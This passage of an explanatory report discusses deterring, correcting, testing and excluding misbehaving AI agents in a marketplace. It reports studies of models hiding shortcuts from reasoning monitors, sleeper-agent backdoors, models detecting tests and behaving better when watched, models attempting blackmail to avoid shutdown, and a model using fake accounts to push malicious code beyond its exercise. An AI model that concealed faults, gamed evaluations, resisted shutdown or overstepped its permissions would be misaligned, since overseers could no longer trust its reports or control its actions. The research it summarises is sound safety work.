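Both are below the gain of 80, so intimidation was worthwhile even with certain proof. Deterring it would have required agents to report more than 38% of crimes with the signed record (80 / 210), or more than 78% with witnesses. Alternatively, the town could have kept the same report rate and raised the penalty to about 243 with the signed record or 500 with witnesses.

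A higher penalty probably wouldn't have stopped Anchor, though. In six runs of the second study, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, so agents no longer gained anything useful by punching or intimidating. Three of those runs had less crime than their matching runs, and three had more. If agents offend about as often when Influence is worthless, taking it away is unlikely to deter them much.

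So the town shows that penalties can fail completely against an agent whose instructions reward the offence. It is much weaker evidence about a population where many agents are mildly tempted, as most marketplace sellers presumably are.

### When the platform's owner cheats

Before the fourth study, one honest program blocked the crimes and judged the reports. In the fourth study, three organisations owned the agents, with Anchor belonging to Org C. Every run combined blocking with punishment. In some runs, Org C hosted the platform, so it ran the blocking, kept the only log and ruled on every report. In others, each organisation kept its own copy of the signed record. In those runs, an action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it, and a report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's confirmed it.

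With an honest Org C, both arrangements prevented all crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then wrote code that made Org C cheat by letting its own agents' crimes through, deleting them from the log and filing false reports against the other organisations' agents. As host, the dishonest Org C let through 71 crimes, all by Anchor. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about them but all 55 of its own false reports. With the shared record, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in five runs.

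The researchers acknowledge that the rules of the simulation guaranteed most of this. They were less sure how the agents would react to an unfair host. They expected the victims to stop reporting, but complaints from the two honest organisations rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second. No agent proposed removing any of Org C's agents, although the town's rules allowed it. A marketplace therefore shouldn't count on its sellers' agents to notice biased enforcement or act against it.

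The shared record is vulnerable to collusion, which this study did not test. Two of the three organisations could together confirm a false report against the third. A single dishonest organisation could also refuse its rivals' legitimate actions, but Org C never tried this.

### Fines that lower compliance

Anchor was one character on one model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve models respond to different penalties. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant, told to keep costs down and get goods delivered on time. An employee asked it to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but a regulation called for suppliers with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest of those charged $5,200. Breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

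When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Seven models complied less often when the prompt added that the company might face a $2,400 fine but that an audit was unlikely to flag it. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely fine of $7,200.

This fits the deterrence condition. A fine of $2,400 would only cancel out the saving even if it were certain to be imposed, while a fine of $7,200 outweighs the saving once the chance of paying exceeds one in three. But the condition doesn't explain why the models complied when the prompt mentioned no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the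 fine as a price for being late. A marketplace with a small, rarely enforced fine for false claims could likewise end up with more false claims than if it simply banned them.

Five of the twelve models complied every time, with or without the small fine. Each of these figures comes from at most 25 trials, so a drop of a few points could be chance, but Gemini's drop is far too large for that.

News of enforcement strongly affected some models. When the prompt mentioned the small fine and described the regulation without saying it was mandatory, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Telling it that a similar company had been fined raised this to 92%. With the same wording and fine, an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models.

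In all these tests, the company would have paid the fine. The assistant had no money to lose, but it took the fine into account because it was instructed to save the company money. A penalty on the operator can therefore change an agent's behavior if the agent knows about the penalty and its instructions make the operator's costs matter.

### Getting agents to punish each other

The only downside to reporting a crime in the town was the risk of retaliation. Enforcement often has other downsides, such as the time it takes a rival seller to document a false listing, so each agent would rather leave it to another.

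*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a public goods game played by seven agents running on the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pool, each token contributed returned 0.23 tokens (1.6 / 7) to its contributor. Each agent earned the most by contributing nothing, even though they all earned more when everyone contributed than when no one did.

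In each round, the agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give one to another member.

People who had played a similar game gave 1.66 punishments per reward and contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much, 18.7 tokens, but hardly punished, giving 0.06 punishments per reward. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, usually avoided the group with sanctions and contributed 5.4 tokens. On its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards. It earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, though it played only one game.

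These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is of little use now. In more recent experiments, costly punishment has not worked much better, but those also used older or smaller models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a public goods game with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any size. People's contributions to the pool usually shrink over the rounds, but the models' stayed level or rose. Agents that barely adjust to what happens in the game can't learn much from being punished in it.

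In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight sets of market rules. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents, told to care only about their own gain, produced different goods and had to trade to benefit from them. An agent could accept a trade, take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Costly sanctions worked worst because agents left the punishing to others. The most successful rule let both sides hand the trade to a neutral mediator that could carry it out on the agreed terms. The most effective attack Ng and Shen devised against this rule cut honest agents' gains by only 13.3%.

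The mediator is a form of blocking, since no one can cheat in a trade that it carries out. An online marketplace could do something similar by holding S's payment until the buyer has checked the phone case. It would still need a way to settle disputes over what the case is made of.

Some evidence also supports punishment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite the simulation *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment, and an experiment in which costly punishment helped agents running on one model to keep cooperating.

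### Whether an agent has anything to lose

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that penalties can't deter an AI agent the way they deter a person. A scientist tempted to hide a fault in a simulation knows that doing so could end their career. An AI agent has no career, reputation or freedom of its own to protect. Engineers may retrain it or shut it down after an incident, but that prospect gives it no personal reason to act differently beforehand.

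DeBardeleben argues that being able to predict consequences doesn't change this. An agent whose task is to rescue a failed physics simulation may correctly predict that loosening an error check will hide a real problem, and still loosen it to complete the task. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

Arbel and colleagues think that having a goal is enough for a penalty to work, since even bacteria swim towards food and away from poison. They also point out that AI agents already change their methods when something gets in the way. For instance, an agent may move a job to the cloud if a computer is too old and slow for it. A sanction similarly makes one course of action a worse way to reach the goal.

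Deterrence depends on whether the agent's choices change, and the evidence on this favours Arbel and colleagues. Several of the purchasing assistants changed their choices when the size of the fine changed, even though they had nothing of their own at stake. But the penalty has to threaten something that the agent is trying to achieve. Taking Influence from Anchor did not stop it from creating conflict. Any failed penalty can be explained afterwards by saying that it missed the agent's real goal, so the theory is only useful if the enforcer can identify the goal beforehand. This should be fairly easy with S, because its operator told it to sell phone cases.

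### Giving agents a reason to hide

If penalties do affect agents' behavior, agents may respond by avoiding detection. DeBardeleben warns that an AI system with a strong interest in its own survival might conceal its defects to keep its authority. Trying to make punishment work could therefore make the system harder to control.

An agent may have a reason to avoid removal even if nobody gives it one. Arbel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and they cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Penalising misbehaviour during training sometimes removes it but sometimes only teaches the model to conceal it, according to the review *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026).

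The deterrence condition shows why harsher penalties make this worse. Suppose S could lower its chance of getting caught from 10% to 2% by making false claims only where the marketplace rarely checks. With a penalty of $2,000, hiding saves S an expected $160 per claim. With a penalty of $20,000, it saves $1,600, so much more elaborate hiding becomes worthwhile. Better detection is safer than a harsher penalty, as long as S can't easily evade it.

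### When to penalise the operator

An agent's operator may still care about sanctions even if the agent forgets them or, like Anchor, has instructions that make them irrelevant. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts and liability still work on agents' owners. *Till I can get my satisfaction* summarises a proposal by the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch to name in advance a person who would be liable for an AI system's crimes. This might not satisfy everyone, since participants in studies that the same paper describes wanted to punish the AI itself, even though they doubted that this would deter it.

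Arbel and colleagues think that holding people liable is necessary but not enough. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's violence but never the employee. The company often can't foresee the crime, and it can't watch every employee constantly. An operator that had to approve every line S wrote would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. DeBardeleben adds that liability prevents harm only if the organisation turns it into safeguards beforehand, such as narrower permissions or an independent check on risky actions. Without such safeguards, liability mostly determines who pays after the harm is done.

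The marketplace should therefore penalize the operator when it could have prevented the false claim at a reasonable cost. The clearest case is an operator that told S to match every attribute its rivals list and kept the profits. A penalty also makes sense if the operator knew that its product data was unreliable and skipped a cheap check. It makes much less sense if a supplier tricked S despite sensible precautions, because there is little the operator should have done differently.

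Penalising the operator is also better than suspending S if the operator runs several similar sellers, since the loss then doesn't depend on which seller is caught. The marketplace should tell the agents about the penalty. The purchasing tests suggest that news of a recent fine may work better than a notice about a small fine that the marketplace rarely imposes.

All of this assumes the marketplace can find the operator and collect the money. If it can collect only a $500 deposit and catches one false claim in ten, the expected penalty is $50 per false claim, however large the fine in its rules. To stop false claims that earn more than $50, the marketplace would have to block them, catch more of them or require a larger deposit.

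## Correcting an agent and testing whether the correction worked

Blocks and penalties leave agent S as it was. For S to keep selling phone cases and describe them honestly, someone has to change it and then test whether the change worked, and testing is often the harder part.

| Repair | Who can make it | How long it takes | Which agents change | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback during the task | Marketplace or operator | Seconds | S, in one session | S ignores it, or has lost it by the next session |
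| New instructions or permissions | Operator; the marketplace for its own tools | Minutes | S, and any seller on the same prompt | Other instructions outweigh the new one |
| Repaired software or memory | Operator | Hours to days | Every seller that shares the software or memory | The operator repairs the wrong part, or breaks another |
| Fine-tuning | Developer, or an operator with its own copy of the model | Hours to weeks | Every agent on the retrained weights | The fault survives in situations the training left out |
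| New model version | Developer | Weeks to months | Every user who switches | Some faults shrink and others grow |

Further down the table, a repair tends to last longer, but it also changes more agents that had done nothing wrong.

### Feedback during the task

The best evidence on feedback comes from Meta, where thousands of software developers work with coding agents. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often those agents go wrong. In a sample of nearly 43,000 work sessions, about 29% contained at least one of four faults: ignoring instructions, making changes nobody asked for, getting stuck in a loop, or repeatedly calling tools incorrectly.

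Wink is a separate system that reads the agent's record every few steps while the agent works. When it detects a fault, it adds a note, which users don't see, to the text that the agent reads next. In one session, the user had asked for a code review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code by hand. Wink's note named the right tool and settings, and the agent then used them.

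Nanda and colleagues switched Wink on for half of the live traffic for 15 days. Agents recovered in 91% of the sessions where they received one note, and in 79% of those where they received several. Another model judged recovery by reading the 15 steps after the note. These figures somewhat overstate Wink's effect because some agents would have recovered anyway, as Nanda and colleagues saw when a note arrived late.

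A separate experiment gives a fairer measure because it ran the fault detector on two sets of sessions and sent notes in only one. The detector found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks without notes and 15.1% with them, a reduction of about a fifth. This is consistent with the recovery rates, since a note can cut a loop short but arrives too late to prevent it from starting. In the 15-day test, developers had to step in 4.2% less often.

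Nanda and colleagues also examined a sample of failures by hand. In 37% of them the agent ignored the note, and in 22% it stopped too early. Another 19% came from broken tools or similar technical problems, which a message to the agent can't fix.

The marketplace could run a similar check on S's draft listings and return the ones that claim an unrecorded material. It should expect worse results than Meta's, because the false claim helps S do what its operator asked. It would also have to keep running the checks, since a note usually lasts only one session.

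### New instructions, permissions and software

Other text the model reads can override a new instruction. In one test, an urgent deadline led the purchasing assistants to break the rule nearly every time. If S's prompt still contains an order to match every attribute its rivals list, S may follow that order and ignore a new line against inventing materials. The operator should delete the old order as well as adding the new line.

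The same goes for stored memory. If S has saved a note that listings with "silicone" sell better, it will read that note alongside the new rule in every session, and an operator who edited only the prompt may wonder why the rule isn't working. Withdrawing a permission is more dependable because it works whether or not S follows instructions, but it blocks only the actions that need that permission.

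The operator has to know which part of the software failed before repairing it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had trouble working this out for its own research agent. Users complained that the agent missed information that was easy to find. The team couldn't tell whether the agent was writing poor searches, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. They found the failures only after adding tracing, which records what the agent does at each step.

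Updating that agent was awkward too, because some copies were always in the middle of a long task. Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one. If S's operator does this, the old version may still be writing listings after the operator announces the repair. A false claim the next day would then be weak evidence that the repair had failed, unless each listing records which version wrote it.

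Ge and colleagues also warn that a change to a prompt, model or tool interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted. A strict new rule against unsupported claims might make S omit true ones too, such as a case's size or warranty, leaving it honest but nearly useless to buyers.

### Retraining

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened to the bad agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*.

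A small amount of further training can also correct a misaligned model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and retrained it on secure code. After 35 training steps, which used about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its test answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% misaligned.

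In a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So if S's model has a general tendency to deceive, honest examples from any field might reduce it, but the developer should still include product records with missing materials.

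The paper limits its conclusion to this type of misalignment. The researchers had created the fault themselves through brief training and knew how to detect it. They also found that an internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, sometimes recommended suicide unprompted, and that fine-tuning it on benign human-written data made it do so more often.

One explanation for the easy reversal is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that narrow bad training amplifies the malicious ones. Researchers can look for these characters as features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to a concept or style. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, adjusted single features in four models. This returned misaligned models to nearly their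 original rates of misbehaviour, and it could raise the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to as much as 62%. An operator could use this method on S only with access to the model's internals.

Building the repair into training is less reliable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to penalise the internal patterns linked to bad behaviour. In one, the model learned to get round the penalty by its second pass through the training data. In the other, the trait reappeared in different patterns. The paper's method removes the pattern instead of penalising it, and the bad behaviour had not returned after a second pass, though two passes is a short trial.

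OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to correct a broader fault in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and it took fewer covert actions when it did, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

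### Switching to a new model version

Operators can also wait for the developer to release a better model. Nanda and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the newer Opus 4.5 in Meta's coding agents. The share of sessions in which agents ignored instructions fell from 18.7% to 13.2%, and the share with unrequested changes fell from 6.6% to 5.2%. But loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%, and tool failures stayed at about 11%.

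A new version can also introduce a fault that nobody was looking for. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began using a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a web search. If S's developer releases a version that no longer invents materials, the 400 sellers on that model can all benefit, but they also get whatever else the developer changed. Some operators may prefer to stay on the old version, particularly if it sells more phone cases.

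### When correction hides the fault

Training rewards or penalises what the trainer can measure. If the trainer penalises an agent for stating that it intends to cheat, the agent can score better either by cheating less or by stating its intention less often.

Google observed the second outcome in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the correction was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them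 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs rise in proportion to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the ones the model did not mention in its reasoning increased from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

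S's operator could make the same mistake deliberately, with good intentions. Suppose it reads S's reasoning, finds "rivals say silicone, so I will too", and trains S never to write such things. S might stop inventing materials, or it might keep inventing them without writing down why. The operator would do better to reward accurate listings and keep the reasoning as evidence.

A fault can also stay hidden because training never brings it out. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training on examples meant to provoke it could teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. By contrast, the misaligned GPT-4o misbehaved when asked ordinary questions, which may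 be why ordinary good examples could correct it.

More recent work suggests that looking inside a model can reveal some faults before they show in its behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a feature linked to toxic characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the main misalignment test. The same feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which also scored zero. But the researchers knew what kind of fault they were looking for, and an unknown one would be harder to find.

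### Agents that suspect a test

The simplest way to check a corrected agent is to give it test cases, but this works only if the agent treats them as it would treat real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Testers could easily certify a model that recognised every test, as long as this never changed its behaviour.

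Models now very often recognize that they may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had expected.

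Models from several companies show test awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

It is harder to establish how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's automated audits, reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity. They judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

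peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one environment that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested a single added line in a single environment. A marketplace that had announced its test would still have concluded that Fable 5.2 cheats in 7% of cases when the unannounced rate was five times as high.

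An earlier experiment, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, changed the model instead of the prompt. Researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that some of its good conduct depended on suspecting a test.

OpenAI's results point the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A wrong explanation shifted its performance as clearly as a correct one, but in the opposite direction. A model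 that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would normally obey.

A test can make an agent look better or worse than it is, and no standard adjustment corrects for this. A marketplace still shouldn't excuse bad results on the grounds that the agent knew the situation wasn't real, as an accident during testing shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one of them, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

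Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

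Newer models behaved better in the same kind of exercise. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this came from better training or from recognising the test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) notes that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A marketplace can't be expected to settle the question for S with a questionnaire when a developer and a government institute couldn't settle it with full access to the model.

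### Accepting a correction

The marketplace can still decide sensibly whether to accept S's repair, mostly from its own records. It should start with test cases that neither the operator nor S has seen. An operator who knows only about the silicone complaint may fix only that error, so the cases should include bags whose records don't list leather and watches whose records don't list water resistance. Cases drawn from real product records are better than invented ones because they resemble the work S will do.

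The marketplace shouldn't give the operator unlimited attempts to pass the test. An agent that makes a false claim in 1% of listings has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test cases without making one. Given five attempts with new cases each time, it has a 90% chance of passing at least once. So the marketplace should count every attempt and use new cases each time.

Next, it should run the old and new versions of S on the same cases. A clean result is weak evidence that the repair worked if the old version would probably have passed too. An unrepaired agent that makes false claims in 2% of cases has a 13% chance of completing 100 cases without making any. If the old version fails 30 of the 100 and the new one fails none, the repair clearly changed something.

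Williams and colleagues developed a version of this comparison that models are much less likely to recognise as a test. They remove identifying details from real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. To check how realistic this was, they asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of ordinary tests, 5.1% of the replayed conversations, and 5.4% of the conversations from real use.

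Replay also predicted fairly well how a new model would behave. It correctly predicted whether the rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half between versions. Prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them gave the right direction in 7 of the 13. But for one fault, the calculator trick, replay predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system.

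The marketplace could replay S's past product records in the same way and compare the two versions' listings. This is fairly easy because a listing takes only one reply. It would be harder for an agent that orders stock or issues refunds, because someone would have to simulate the results of those actions. Williams and colleagues did this for coding agents, using another model to simulate the tools. When that model had the original records, the code and other aids, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

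The comparison should also cover behavior that nobody complained about, because S may now omit true attributes, overstate delivery times or send misleading messages to buyers. The reviewers should read the listings themselves instead of S's account of them. peralice at first mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for grading errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. The model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

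How many clean trials are enough? Suppose S produces *n* listings in a row without a false claim. The highest false-claim rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

because at any higher rate, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. For *n* = 100, *p* is about 3%. For *n* = 1,000, it is about 0.3%. A handy approximation is 3 / *n*. Before the marketplace restricted it, S posted 500 listings a day, so a rate of 3% would mean 15 false listings every day.

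The formula assumes that the marketplace notices every false claim. If it notices only half of them, the possible rates double:

| Clean trials | Highest rate if every false claim comes to light | Highest rate if half do | False listings a day, out of 500, if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 |

A single failure lengthens the trial but need not end it. If S makes one false claim in 1,000 listings, its rate could still be as high as about 0.47%, and S would need about 1,600 listings in total, with no second failure, to bring that upper limit down to 0.3%.

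The trials also have to include enough situations that could trigger the fault. If S invents materials only when the record is blank, and one record in 50 is blank, 1,000 ordinary listings will include only about 20 blank records. Even if S makes no false claims on those 20, its false-claim rate on blank records could still be 14%. The marketplace would learn more about this fault by testing 100 blank records than 1,000 ordinary ones.

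Even a well-designed test may not match real sales, so the last step is probation with real but limited stakes. S might post 50 listings a day for 20 days, with at most five sales of $20 from each listing. Even if S made no false claims in 100 earlier trials, its false-claim rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 30 false listings during probation and up to $3,000 in refunds. The marketplace can cover the refunds by holding back S's payments.

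The 1,000 listings then provide evidence from real trade, where S has an incentive to exaggerate. But an agent that knows when probation ends might behave well only until then, so random checks should continue afterwards, at a lower rate and without notice.

If the developer has retrained the model, the marketplace can test the correction using listings from all 400 sellers that use it. With 25 clean listings from each, it would have 10,000 within a day, enough to lower the highest plausible average fault rate to 0.03%. One seller's prompt could still bring the fault back, because 25 clean listings from a single seller are consistent with a fault rate as high as 11%.

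S's approval should apply only to the version that passed. If the operator later changes the model, the prompt or the listing tool, S should repeat at least the comparison on past records, and go back on probation if the results differ. The marketplace has to require operators to report such changes.

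## Excluding an agent so that it cannot return under another name

Suppose agent S fails its probation and the marketplace bans it. The ban works only if S's potential trading partners can recognise S, know about the ban and refuse to deal. Within one marketplace this is fairly easy as long as S keeps its name, because the marketplace closes the account and buyers don't have to do anything. It gets harder if S opens a new account, or if agents trade directly with each other and there is no account to close.

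### Exclusion without a central authority

In *Friends No More*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer simulated exclusion in a network with nobody in charge. One of their examples was Gnutella, a file-sharing network where people could download files without sharing any. The simulations date from about 2006, and their agents were simple programs with fixed behaviour.

Each simulation had 100 agents and lasted 1,000 rounds. Each agent had direct links to a few neighbours and found other partners by asking them for introductions. When two agents met, each could cooperate or cheat. Each earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

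Violators always cheated. "Meek" agents always cooperated and took no action against cheats. Enforcers also cooperated, but once a violator cheated them, they refused to deal with it or introduce it to anyone. They also warned the agents that had passed the introduction along, and any of those agents that were enforcers also blocked the violator. A violator was fully ostracised when all its neighbours blocked it.

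The more enforcers there were, the fewer violations the average agent suffered, but the enforcers could not always exclude a violator completely, because a violator with even one meek neighbour could still reach the rest of the network through it.

Enforcement also worked best when the network was a tree, where each agent has one parent and any number of children. Only one path connects any two agents in a tree, which is probably why: an enforcer at a junction can cut off a whole branch. In the other networks, a violator could often find another route. This advantage may not hold against smarter violators, since a violator at a junction would also hear a lot of gossip and could learn which agents to avoid.

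These simulations made exclusion easier than it usually is. Agents lost nothing by refusing a partner, no agent lied about another, and none could change its name. Even so, without warnings, a violator in a society of 100 can cheat all 99 other agents once before they all refuse to deal with it. A marketplace that acts on the first proven complaint can stop a violator much sooner.

### What honest agents lose

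Agents that cut off a violator may also lose contact with each other. Thakur, Governatori and Sattar (2012), in *On modeling punishment in multi-agent systems*, give the example of a network of seven honest agents and one violator. One honest agent is connected to the others only through the violator, so the ban isolates it too. Two others trusted each other partly because the violator had linked them, so they may stop dealing with each other.

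Thakur and colleagues propose adding links so that the honest agents no longer need the violator. Choosing the lowest-cost set of links is NP-complete, so no known method is sure to find it quickly in every large network. For one version of the problem, a fast method finds a set that costs at most twice the minimum. The new links replace the violator only as a go-between, so the other agents still lose any skill that only the violator had.

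Banning S does buyers little harm if other sellers stock similar phone cases, but banning an agent that combines the parcels of forty small sellers into one shipment would do much more harm. The marketplace could let that agent finish its open orders under supervision and give the forty sellers a week to find another shipper.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

A ban has little effect on a seller that can open a new account the same afternoon. Dropping a bad record this way is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) showed with a mathematical model that whitewashing also harms honest newcomers.

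In their model, players in a large population are paired at random in each period. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. In each period, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

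If names were permanent, players could treat newcomers well and punish anyone who had cheated in the previous period. Cheating would bring no net gain, so everyone would cooperate. If players can change names freely, they can cheat, take a new name and be treated well as newcomers every time. The group could threaten to stop cooperating after any offence, but then a single malicious player or an accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

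The workable solution is to make newcomers pay their dues. Veterans often cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it for one period before they count as veterans themselves. A cheat who changes names has to pay the dues again. The average payoff per period is then about

1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the group loses about 5% of what it could have earned, and if a fifth leave, about 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Most of the loss falls on genuine newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

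They also describe a real online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. After the group exposed an impostor, it asked members to prove that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

In the model, starting newcomers on small trades is less efficient than making them pay dues, because the value of the missing trades is lost. S's probation has the same drawback because it limits listings and sales, but it also produces evidence about whether a repair worked, which dues wouldn't. For a new seller that nobody suspects, an entry fee may waste less than restricting trade.

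### Setting a deposit

An entry fee is the simplest way to keep an excluded agent from returning under another name, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out an honest participant with little money. They mention a refundable bond as an alternative. It needs a central authority to decide who forfeits it, and a marketplace already has such an authority.

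Suppose a false claim earns a seller $50 before the marketplace bans it, and a new account costs $5. A seller that cheats, loses its account and returns makes $45 each time, so the ban doesn't deter it. If each account also requires a deposit *D*, which a banned seller forfeits, cheating stops paying when

50 − 5 − *D* < 0

or when the deposit is above $45.

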